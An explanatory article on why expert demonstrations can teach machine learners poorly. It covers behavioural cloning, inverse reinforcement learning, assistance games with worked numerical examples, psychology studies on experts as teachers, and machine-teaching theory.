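# Learning from demonstration versus learning from teaching: why showing what to do may be a poor training signal for machines

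## What it means to demonstrate and what it means to teach

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine learning methods in which a system learns a skill from records of a person or another system performing it. A robot arm can learn air hockey from recordings of people steering it. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating the games of professional players. Large language models are first trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote, and Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, count this as arguably a kind of imitation too.

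A person who performs a task well is normally trying to get it done, which does not in itself make the performance useful to an onlooker. A teacher chooses what the learner sees or hears to improve how the learner later performs, whether the learner is a child, a robot or a language model. Sometimes the best performance is also the best lesson. In other cases, a machine can copy an expert's flawless performance and still fail when something differs from what the expert showed.

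### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a person making coffee efficiently while a robot watches. This is a good way to get coffee but, they argue, an inefficient way to teach a robot to get it. The person would do better to explain the steps, show where the backup coffee is, and show what to do when the pot has been on the heating plate too long. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol and try making coffee under guidance, even if the first results are undrinkable.

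At each moment the kitchen is in some state $s$, which includes where the pot stands, how much coffee the jar holds, and whether the machine is on. The learner takes an action $a$, and the state changes. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action. A reward expresses the goal as a score, such as points for a full cup and a deduction for every minute it takes. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected total reward, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. An expert demonstration is a record of states and actions, $d = (s_1, a_1), \ldots, (s_n, a_n)$, from someone or something trying to do the task as well as possible.

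Behavioural cloning, one of two standard ways to learn from such a record, treats it as an ordinary prediction problem in which the policy predicts the expert's action from the state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs. This penalty is near zero when the policy gives the expert's action a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Nothing in the formula refers to coffee, so a policy can score well without any representation of what the movements are for.

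For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output. The outputs often include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps the teacher writes before its answer. Despite its name, a teacher model is demonstrating if it answers questions as well as it can without regard to what the student will learn from the answers.

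Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal instead of copying her actions. In Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's formulation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt, the task is to measure someone's behaviour and determine the reward that it maximises. A robot that sees a person walk past the kettle to the coffee machine infers that she values coffee more than tea, then works out its own way of making coffee. A goal can still apply in a different kitchen, where a recorded sequence of arm movements would fail. The robot should not adopt the person's desire for coffee as its own, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give it the fixed objective of serving her reward, which it learns more about as it watches. The method requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals, usually that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, as if no robot were there.

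### Two quantities to maximise

Let $J(d)$ be the reward the demonstrator collects while producing demonstration $d$. Let $A$ be the learning procedure, so that $A(d)$ is the policy the learner has after training on $d$. The expert and the teacher then solve different problems:

$$d_{\text{expert}} = \arg\max_d \; J(d) \qquad\qquad d_{\text{teacher}} = \arg\max_d \; J(A(d))$$

The expert picks the behaviour that does the task best, while the teacher picks the behaviour that will best help the learner learn to do the task, regardless of how well the teacher performs while teaching.

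In this invented example, a slower demonstration teaches a machine better than an expert's efficient one. A cup of coffee is worth 10 points, each minute spent making it subtracts 1, and a morning without coffee scores 0. On the day of the demonstration, the coffee jar is full. Using the jar takes two minutes and scores 8, while fetching the reserve tin from the cupboard takes four minutes and scores 6, so an expert uses the jar. The learner simply repeats the recorded movements, but the jar is empty on three mornings in ten. A learner trained on the jar demonstration averages 5.6 points a morning (8 on seven mornings, 0 on three). A learner trained on the tin demonstration fetches the tin every day, even when the jar is full, and averages 6.

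The advantage is small and depends on the details. If the jar is empty only one morning in ten, the learner that copied the efficient expert averages 7.2, and the detour is the worse lesson. The two demonstrations break even at one morning in four. The learning procedure also matters. A learner that already knows how to use the jar, and learns from the second demonstration only that the cupboard holds more coffee, will use whichever source it needs and average 7.4. So how well a demonstration teaches depends on the learner and on the situations the learner will face.

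A demonstrator may care about both the reward while the robot watches and the reward once it acts alone, since someone still drinks the coffee made during the lesson. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count both. In the invented kitchen, with the jar empty three mornings in ten, the person gives up 2 points once by taking the detour, and the learner that repeats the movements gains 0.4 points a morning, which makes up the loss after five mornings. A demonstration like this, chosen to inform the learner even if the task goes less well, is an instructive demonstration. The researchers prove that in some games it does better than expert behaviour, even when the robot expects an expert.

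Teaching need not take the form of demonstration. Hillier and colleagues organise their survey around the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between imitative learning, where the learner copies, and instructive learning, where an expert sets out to teach. They list feedback, explanation, demonstration and building a curriculum as means of instruction. Demonstration also appears under imitative learning, but they also count it as instruction because the teacher can put additional intent into choosing and presenting the examples, for instance by narrating a process to draw attention to one part of it.

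Teaching requires more knowledge than demonstrating. Maximising $J(d)$ requires knowing the task, while maximising $J(A(d))$ also requires knowing something about $A$, including what the learner already knows and what it will learn from an example. This is a good practical reason why engineers so often settle for expert demonstrations, which they can collect from anyone who is good at the task without considering how the learner will use them.

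### When the best performance is also the best lesson

Suppose the learner has the same information and abilities as the expert, and the demonstrations cover every situation the learner will later meet. With enough data, behavioural cloning can then reproduce the expert's policy. If that policy is optimal, $J(A(d))$ is at its maximum, so a teacher might reduce the number of examples the learner needs but could not improve its final performance.

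The conditions depend on several unstated assumptions. One is that the learner can infer the goal from the behaviour, which matters when it has to do something other than copy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions are generally consistent with the same observed behaviour. Someone who walks straight to the coffee machine and fills one cup may love coffee, or may want anything hot as fast as possible, and an observer could tell which only if the machine broke.

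Another assumption is that the learner stays in the states the expert visited. The cloning penalty is an average over the recorded states, and an expert who never spills the grounds leaves no record of how to clean them up. A learner that spills them is in a state its training did not cover, and its performance may get worse from there. On-policy training uses situations or text that the learner itself produced, so that the training includes the learner's mistakes.

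The third is that the learner can do what the expert does. The person in the kitchen may remember buying coffee yesterday, while the robot has only its camera. Facts that the expert can use but the learner will not have are called privileged information, and the learner cannot faithfully copy a policy that depends on them. The learner may also lack the expert's ability. Some distillation researchers report a capacity gap, meaning that a student model may learn less from a much stronger teacher model than from a weaker one.

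### Mistakes are a different complaint

Much of the literature on imperfect demonstrations is about something else, namely that people make errors. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, give a clean statement of it. Their human demonstrators miss the puck in air hockey, press the wrong button on the joystick or take a roundabout path. They write the recorded action as

$$a = a^* + \epsilon$$

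where $a^*$ is the action the person meant to show and $\epsilon$ is an error from some unknown distribution that can vary with the state. A robot that clones $a$ learns the errors along with the skill. Their remedy treats each recorded action as a stand-in for all the actions within some radius of it, and looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays inside those bounds. A wide radius suits inexperienced demonstrators and a narrow one suits experts, since a wide radius also lets the policy drift away from what people actually did. In tests that included data from 20 human demonstrators, the method learned more effective policies than the existing ones they compared it with.

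If $\epsilon$ is zero, every action is exactly what the person intended, but the record of the efficient cup of coffee still contains nothing about the cupboard. A demonstration can be free of error and still uninformative, and neither cleaning the data nor hiring a more skilful demonstrator will fix that. Greater skill may even make the demonstration less informative, if the more skilful demonstrator spills less.

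The two problems can also be hard for the learner to tell apart. A deliberate trip to the cupboard counts as $a^*$ on Sagheb and Losey's definition, because the person meant to show it. But the learner has only the recording, in which one long detour among twenty quick runs looks a lot like a mistake. A method built to discount inefficient behaviour could discount the lesson. Evidence that "quality" matters is often ambiguous in the same way. Hillier and colleagues cite a result in which imitation of 70,000 human demonstrations outperformed imitation of 240,000 trajectories from artificial agents, and take it as a sign of how much demonstration quality matters. The totals alone don't show whether the human records contained fewer errors or more of what the learner needed.

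### Whether people who perform well also teach well

The idea that a great performer can be a poor teacher comes from experience with people and is older than this research. Psychologists have tested parts of it.

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) is the largest of these projects, with 8,693 adult participants over a series of studies. The main task was Word Scramble, in which a player has 60 seconds to find words on a board of 16 letters. *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More*, from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, describes the design. More than 1,100 people played the game and then said whose advice they would like; they strongly preferred the best performers. In the second study, 100 advisers played six rounds each, wrote advice for future players and rated it. The best performers thought they had given the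 best advice. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,085 new players to receive advice or none. Those in the advice group played one round, read the advice of a randomly chosen adviser, and played five more.

The advice helped, but advice from the best performers helped no more on average than advice from anyone else. A similar experiment with darts had much the same result. Recipients still rated the top performers' advice as more helpful, although they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, two assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded the advice for seven properties, such as how articulate, authoritative or actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that number did not correlate with how much the advice improved their play.

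This finding of no difference is weaker than the folk belief that stars make bad coaches. The advisers were also ordinary participants with six rounds of practice, so the "best performers" were the best of a casual field, not people with ten years of training. Young (2022) adds two limits in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*. The researchers tested only advice on how to do something, and a successful investor's tips on what to buy might be worth having even if she cannot teach investing. They also measured only short-term gains, and players with more time might have made use of the longer lists.

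Levari and colleagues suggest some reasons for the result. Long practice may make the fundamentals so automatic that a skilled player does not think to mention them. Skilled players may not be good at explaining, or they may give more advice than anyone can act on at once.

In *The curse of expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task, and in a second study she manipulated the level of expertise. In both, people with more expertise predicted worse, and techniques meant to stop them underestimating the times did not help. Her results suggest that people of intermediate skill may predict best. According to a retelling on the blog of OpenSesame, an online-course company, the task was using voicemail on a mobile phone, and the failed techniques were having experts recall their own first attempts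 and giving them a list of common difficulties. Tullis and Feder (2022) describe a wider bias in medicine, law, education and business, in which people's own knowledge contaminates their estimates of what others know. In the notation above, Hinds's experts know the task but have a poor model of $A$.

The follow-up is the most useful of these studies because it found an advantage for each kind of instructor. In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners teach novices to wire electronic circuits. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better on the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But novices taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field, which Hinds and colleagues attribute to the abstract concepts. Which instructor taught better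 therefore depends on which tasks go into $J$. Testing learners only on the task they were shown would favor the beginners and miss the experts' advantage on the new task.

Research on medical and other tutors is similarly unsettled. *A prospective randomized trial of content expertise versus process expertise* reviews studies of small-group teaching in which students taught by subject experts learned more, and later studies in which that advantage disappeared when the groups used highly structured cases. Whoever wrote those cases may have already done part of the teaching.

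These results are suggestive at best for machines. They mostly concern advice, and a demonstration is a different kind of signal. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) points out that watching a tennis teacher serve may give a more accurate picture of her serve than her own analysis. An expert who forgets to mention her grip still shows it. Some of the proposed explanations may also not apply to machines, since a machine that trains on millions of examples is unlikely to be overwhelmed by a long list of tips.

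The larger gap is that the advisers in these experiments were trying to teach. They wrote for future players or instructed novices, so their mistakes were failed attempts to maximise $J(A(d))$. Expert demonstrations raise a more basic problem, which is that the demonstrator may not be trying to maximise it at all. This can happen without any human weakness. A planning program with perfect knowledge of the kitchen, no habits to forget and no trouble explaining itself will still walk straight to the full jar if its only objective is $J(d)$.

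## Why efficient behaviour can hide the goal

Since many goals can lead to the same efficient behaviour, an expert demonstration may leave a robot unsure what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the lesson as a game between the person and the robot. If the game is small enough, one can calculate exactly how much reward they lose when the person demonstrates efficient behaviour instead of choosing actions that teach the goal better.

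### One reward, and only one player who knows it

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same world and collect the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which represents what the human wants, and only the human knows its value. Both players know the prior, which is the probability of each value of $\theta$ before anyone acts. At each step, both see the state $s$, then the human takes an action $a^H$ and the robot an action $a^R$. Each sees the other's action, and both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The best solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Later authors often call these problems assistance games.

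The reward contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The human benefits when the robot knows more about $\theta$, because the robot then acts better on her behalf, and the robot benefits from learning because its reward is the same as hers. So she will teach only to the extent that teaching increases that reward.

The robot keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$, called its belief, and updates it after each human action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief, and the human's knowledge of $\theta$. The human's best action can therefore depend on what the robot already knows.

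Learning from demonstration is the special case with two phases. The human acts while the robot watches in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. The robot gets no more evidence about $\theta$ during deployment, so its best policy is the one that maximizes reward for the average $\theta$ under its belief.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the human acts as if no robot were there, which the researchers call the demonstration-by-expert assumption. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's fixed policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to an expert. The remaining question is whether acting as an expert is the human's best response to that robot.

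### Two staples, or one of each

The players in the researchers' example make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earn

$$\theta p + (1-\theta) q.$$

The robot starts with every value of $\theta$ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items, in any mix. The robot sees them, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

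Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human likes staples very slightly better. Two staples are worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$ to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. Every other expert with $\theta$ below 0.5 does the same, even one who has no use for paperclips, so the robot can conclude only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The average over that range is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. The human and the robot then have 92 staples in total, worth $92 \times 0.51 = 46.92$ to her.

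If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn. A true expert would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5, so the robot concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The total is 51 of each, worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The robot's conclusion is slightly wrong, but it leads to a better choice than the correct but vaguer one it drew from the two staples.

The same sums show when the sacrifice is worth making. Given how the robot responds, the human is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. She should make two staples if

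$$92(1-\theta) > 51, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \theta < \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446,$$

and two paperclips if

$$92\,\theta > 51, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \theta > \tfrac{51}{92} \approx 0.554.$$

In between she should make one of each, which the expert does only at the single point 0.5.

The arrangement is stable because neither player can gain by changing alone. If the robot learns that the human follows this new rule, it infers from one of each that $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$. The average of $\theta$ over that range is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that $\theta$ is below $41/92$, and making 90 staples is still its best reply.

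### How much the theorem claims

Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$. Theorem 3 of the paper is that there exist apprenticeship games in which

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

In some games, if the robot responds as well as it can to an expert, the human does best by not behaving as one. The office game is the whole proof, since one example is enough to show that such games exist. The theorem does not cover all games, or even most, and it does not measure how much teaching helps.

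The gain disappears if the rules let the robot make 90 staples or 90 paperclips but not 50 of each. The robot then needs to know only which item the human prefers, and the expert's two staples show that. At $\theta = 0.49$ the expert's choice leads to 46.92, while making one of each leads to at most 46.9. The two staples still don't show how strongly she prefers staples, but none of the robot's decisions now depend on that.

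Even under the original rules, the gain from teaching is small on average. Across all values of $\theta$, the expert and the robot average 69 points a game, and the teacher and the robot average about 69.27. If the robot knew $\theta$ from the start, the average would rise only to about 69.28. The instructive demonstration therefore recovers nearly all the points lost to the robot's ignorance, but that loss is less than half of one percent. The human at $\theta = 0.49$ gains almost 9 percent because the hidden information matters in her case, but teacher and expert act differently for only about 11 percent of possible values of $\theta$.

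The theorem shows that expert behaviour is not always the best lesson, but it does not establish how often the difference is large enough to matter.

### A lesson on a simulated map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could solve the office game by working through every possibility. For larger problems they use an approximation, which requires the reward to be linear in a set of features. A feature is a measurable property of the state, such as closeness to a certain point on a map. The feature counts of a path $\tau$, written $\phi(\tau)$, are the totals of each feature along the path. The path's reward is $\phi(\tau)^\top \theta$, the sum of these counts after each is multiplied by its weight in $\theta$.

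A robot that assumes an expert ends up with a policy whose expected feature counts match the ones it observed. A demonstrator who knows this can work backwards. She first computes $\phi_\theta$, the feature counts the robot would expect from someone with her true $\theta$, and then chooses the path

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau} \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta \; - \; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

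The first term is the reward she collects. The second is a penalty for showing the robot feature counts that differ from those she wants it to see, and $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to avoid that. If $\eta$ is zero, she acts as an expert. The expert's path can have a large penalty because $\phi_\theta$ is an average over the many paths that a slightly erratic person with her goal might take, and the most rewarding path may differ greatly from that average.

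Ideally the penalty would measure regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on the $\theta$ it inferred instead of the true one. Computing regret for every candidate path would take too long, so the penalty uses the distance between feature counts instead.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulation. In the first half of each run, a program playing the human steered a robot from the middle of a square grid while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The features measured closeness to particular points, whose positions both players knew, and each weight in $\theta$ was a random number between $-1$ and $1$. One version of the program was an expert demonstrator and the other used the rule above. The researchers ran both versions on the same 500 sets of weights with 3 features and again with 10.

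They illustrate the difference with a single map that has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards ends up much closer to the truth. Knowing about the second area helps a robot that starts from a random square, since that area may be much nearer.

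The team used three measures: the robot's regret, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the paths those rewards implied. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, but the instructive demonstrations did better on all of them ($p < 0.0001$ in each case). The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers take to mean that a goal with fewer parts is easier to teach.

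### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

The robot's inference method uses a model of the human in which a parameter, $\lambda$, sets how close to optimal her actions are. At $\lambda = 0$ the modelled human acts at random, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit she stops making mistakes. In a follow-up experiment with the instructive demonstrator, regret was lowest at an intermediate value of $\lambda$, so even with a careful teacher, the robot did best when its model allowed for some mistakes.

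Suppose a map has one place worth 10 points and another worth either 9 or 1. A person who never makes mistakes goes to the first place and stays there in both cases. A robot that expects perfection therefore predicts the same path either way, and the person can't show it which value is right. A robot that expects random movement learns nothing from any path. But a robot that expects a mostly sensible person, who occasionally ends up somewhere second-best, can learn from a visit to the other place, because such a person is far more likely to go there if it is worth 9 than if it is worth 1.

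This robot does not model the demonstrator as teaching. It treats the deliberate detour as the kind of mistake that someone with this goal would make, and so it infers the correct goal.

### What the demonstrator has to know

The grid experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold. Both demonstrators were programs, so the result doesn't show whether a person would find the informative path. The instructive program also had access to the robot's inference method and could compute in advance what the robot would expect to see, and the researchers tuned $\eta$ beforehand. Few people showing a robot around a kitchen could do any of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method for computing optimal pairs treats both players as programmable, which real people are not, though they think it could help train people to teach better.

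The reward was linear in a list of features that both players knew, so the human had to convey only the weights. If she cared about something not on the list, such as noise, no path could have taught the robot that. Features can be added, including combinations of existing ones, but someone has to think of them first. The narrower advantage with 10 features also suggests that a longer list makes teaching harder.

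Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nonetheless conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach. This is a prediction about people, and only experiments with human demonstrators can test it.

### When the robot expects a teacher

So far the human has adapted to a robot that assumes she is an expert, but the robot could adapt too. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) compares such a robot to a pragmatic listener, who considers why a speaker chose these words and not others. If the robot takes into account that the human is choosing her actions to inform it, it can infer more from each one.

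A learner can also read too much into a demonstration. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but is unsure about the grass. If grass is allowed and both routes are equally short, an expert is equally likely to take either, while a teacher would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out undecided, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is an expert, its probability that grass is forbidden rises from one half to two thirds. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person is in fact an expert, who may have taken the pavement by chance.

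Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of error is the worse one to risk. Let $H_0$ be a human who acts as an expert and $R_0$ the robot's best response to her. Let $H_1$ be a human who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ the robot's best response to $H_1$. Write $U_{ij}$ for the payoff they share when human $H_i$ meets robot $R_j$. Then in any such game

$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}.$$

Each step follows from a definition. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so no other robot does better with her. $H_1$ is defined as an improvement on $H_0$, so she does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ does no better with $H_0$ than $R_0$ does. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an expert ($R_0$ with $H_1$) therefore never does worse than a robot that mistakes an expert for a teacher ($R_1$ with $H_0$). On recorded human demonstrations, the robot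 that expected a teacher gained nothing even when the people were teaching.

In the office game, the robot's best replies are the same whichever human it expects. But the choice matters a great deal in a game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use to argue for the other side.

They start from a limit on what a robot can learn from an expert. Suppose an action is optimal under the true goal $\theta^*$ and also under a rival goal $\theta'$. If $k$ actions are optimal under $\theta^*$ and $m$ are optimal under $\theta'$, with $k$ no larger than $m$, and the robot's prior probabilities for the two goals are $b$ and $1-b$, then seeing the action can raise its probability for $\theta^*$ to at most

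$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)},$$

even if the human never makes a mistake. They call this an inference ceiling. The two thirds in the pavement example is such a ceiling, with $k=1$, $m=2$ and $b=1/2$.

In their game, a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player adds one more, the human first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. An expert who wants A puts her block at the side, and an expert who wants B may put hers in either place. If the robot's prior probability for A is below one third, seeing a block at the side cannot raise that probability above one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. The robot also completes B if the human puts her block on top, so a human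 who wants A cannot get it with either move.

A robot that expects the human to teach solves this problem easily. A human who wants B can always start with the top, which is no worse for her, so the robot can infer that a human who starts with the side wants A. The table shows the average points for the two blocks when the prior for A is 0.2.

| | Robot expects an expert | Robot expects a teacher |
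|---|---|---|
| Human acts as an expert | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking. The lowest is for an expert who wants B but puts her block at the side half the time, after which the robot builds A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that the robot may have the wrong model of the human, but reply that a robot that expects a teacher responds more readily to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome. The table also supports this. In the right-hand column, a human who wants B and gets A can learn to start with the top, whereas in the left-hand column a human who wants A gets B whatever she learns. Which robot is better depends on whether its users will have time to learn how it interprets their actions. For a single encounter with a stranger, Milli and Dragan's caution seems the better guide.

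Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove that, in some games, one round of this mutual adaptation is enough to reach an optimal solution, and that a program can find it with about as little computation as if the robot already knew the goal. These games must meet a strict condition, which is that each possible goal has its own signalling action and no signal leaves the human worse off. The office game fails the second part because signalling at $\theta = 0.49$ leaves the human 0.02 worse off. They checked the results only by computation on the block game.

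### Larger games

The games above are tiny, partly because larger ones are hard to solve. The original method considers every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With 5 actions and 10 goals, there are $5^{10}$ such rules, nearly 10 million. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) noticed that most of this work is unnecessary. The human knows everything relevant, so once the program has a plan for the robot, it can calculate her best action directly and discard the other rules. Their method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, as long as she is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones.

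They applied it to a kitchen in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot tell the robot which. In the solutions to the larger versions, the human took actions that were worse for making the meal but showed more clearly which meal they wanted, and the robot learned faster and earned more reward as a result. No one had written teaching into these games, so this is some evidence that the office game is not a special case, although the human was still simulated.

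The largest test used Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house without being told what the house should look like. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant predicts what the human will do next and which blocks belong in the house, and uses these predictions to search through possible future actions. With a simulated human, it built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built at most 7 percent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. If it built the walls too high and the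 player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra height.

This is strong evidence that a robot can act usefully while unsure of the goal, but much weaker evidence about teaching. During training, the simulated human chose her actions based only on the state of the building and her goal, not on what the assistant had worked out, so she could not decide that it needed a clearer hint. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this by citing a result that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and her goal, but in the 2016 proof the human's policy also depends on the robot's belief. The experiment did not compare players who taught with players who simply built, so it is still unknown whether teaching helps at this scale.

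In most of these solutions, the players also agree on what each action means before they start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who must work this out over many rounds. In each round the human may have a different goal, the assistant sees only her action, and both then see the reward. The researchers give a learning procedure for each player. When both players follow these procedures, they are guaranteed, in the long run, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The researchers also prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. The human changes her policy only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. This removes the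 need for prior agreement, but requires the human to follow a demanding algorithm.

All of this assumes that the two players want the same thing. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers several people with different preferences who demonstrate to one robot, which then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone who chooses a demonstration for its effect on the robot may now mislead it, for example by exaggerating a preference to outweigh other people's. To do so, they must pick an option they like less during the demonstration, and the paper examines how far this discourages them.

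## How to choose the most informative demonstrations

In the office game, the human had only three possible demonstrations, so finding the best one was easy. Someone teaching a robot to drive could show it thousands of different things. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose among them. Given a target and a learner whose learning procedure $A$ the teacher knows, the problem is to find the smallest set of examples $D$ that leads the learner to the target:

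$$\min_D \; |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi^*) - J(A(D)) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in performance that the teacher will accept.

### Two examples in place of a hundred

Suppose a machine has to learn how long coffee can stand on a heating plate before it becomes undrinkable. The limit is between 0 and 100 minutes. Each example is a time labeled drinkable or undrinkable, and the machine guesses that the limit is halfway between the longest time labeled drinkable and the shortest time labeled undrinkable.

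The machine needs roughly 100 examples at random times to get within a minute of the limit, since only the two nearest the limit matter. A machine that chooses its own questions needs six, because it can start at 50 minutes and halve the remaining range with each answer. A teacher who knows the limit is 37 minutes needs two examples, a drinkable pot at 36 minutes and an undrinkable one at 38. To get within six seconds, the machine needs about ten times as many random examples, or nine questions of its own, but still only two examples from the teacher. For an error of $e$, as a fraction of the range, the machine needs on the order of $1/e$ random examples or $\log(1/e)$ questions, while the teacher needs two examples. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses the same comparison to argue that teaching needs a different theory from learning.

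Even here, the best lesson depends on the learner. Pots at 7 and 67 minutes would also teach this machine the right answer, because it guesses the midpoint, which is 37. A machine that instead guessed the shortest undrinkable time it had seen would answer 67. The pots at 36 and 38 minutes work for any machine whose guess fits the examples, so they suit a teacher who doesn't know how the machine guesses.

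*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1991) measures how hard a class of rules is to teach by its teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to uniquely identify any rule in the class. If the coffee limit is a whole number of minutes, the teaching dimension is 2. For rules that require several conditions to hold at once, it is $\min(r+2,\, n+1)$, where $r$ of the $n$ possible conditions matter (quoted in *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*).

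If a good cup of coffee must meet 3 conditions out of a possible 20, five examples are enough to show which 3. Two good cups that differ in all 17 irrelevant respects show that none of those matters. Three bad cups, each failing a different one of the 3 conditions, show that all three are necessary. An expert makes no bad cups, so a record of expert coffee-making could contain at most the two good ones.

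### Where a demonstration should start

For a task that takes many steps, the teacher can choose the situation in which the demonstration begins. Suppose a robot knows that the penalty for each minute on a road is 1 point, but not the penalty $m$ for a minute in mud. If the teacher can take either five minutes of road or one minute of mud, and she takes the road, then $m$ is at least 5. If she crosses the mud when the road would take seven minutes, $m$ is at most 7. Together, the two demonstrations show that $m$ is between 5 and 7. The robot would learn almost nothing about $m$ from a demonstration in which the road is the shorter route, however well she drove.

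Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, automate this choice for a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, now with weights $w$. If the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, the learner infers that $a$ is at least as good as every alternative $b$:

$$w^\top \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0 .$$

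Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the list of expected feature totals after taking $a$ in $s$ and then acting as the expert does. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side.

The teaching program draws many random sets of weights and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities so far. For each possible starting point, it works out the expert's path, then picks the start whose path rules out the most sets of weights. It repeats this until few enough sets remain. Picking the best next demonstration each time may not produce the best set of demonstrations overall. But Cakmak and Lopes prove that if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, this method achieves at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent, where $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms) of the best possible reduction in uncertainty.

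Every demonstration in this method is entirely expert behaviour. The teacher only has to choose a revealing situation and, unlike the human in the office game, doesn't have to act less efficiently.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the program on small maps with three features. On a map with one goal and two kinds of terrain, a single demonstration was enough, and the program started it where two routes were almost equally good. A map with two goals required more than one demonstration, because a path to one goal could also mean the expert was avoiding the other. A learner that saw expert demonstrations from random starting points needed, on average, 16 times as many demonstrations to do about as well on the first map and 8 times as many on the second.

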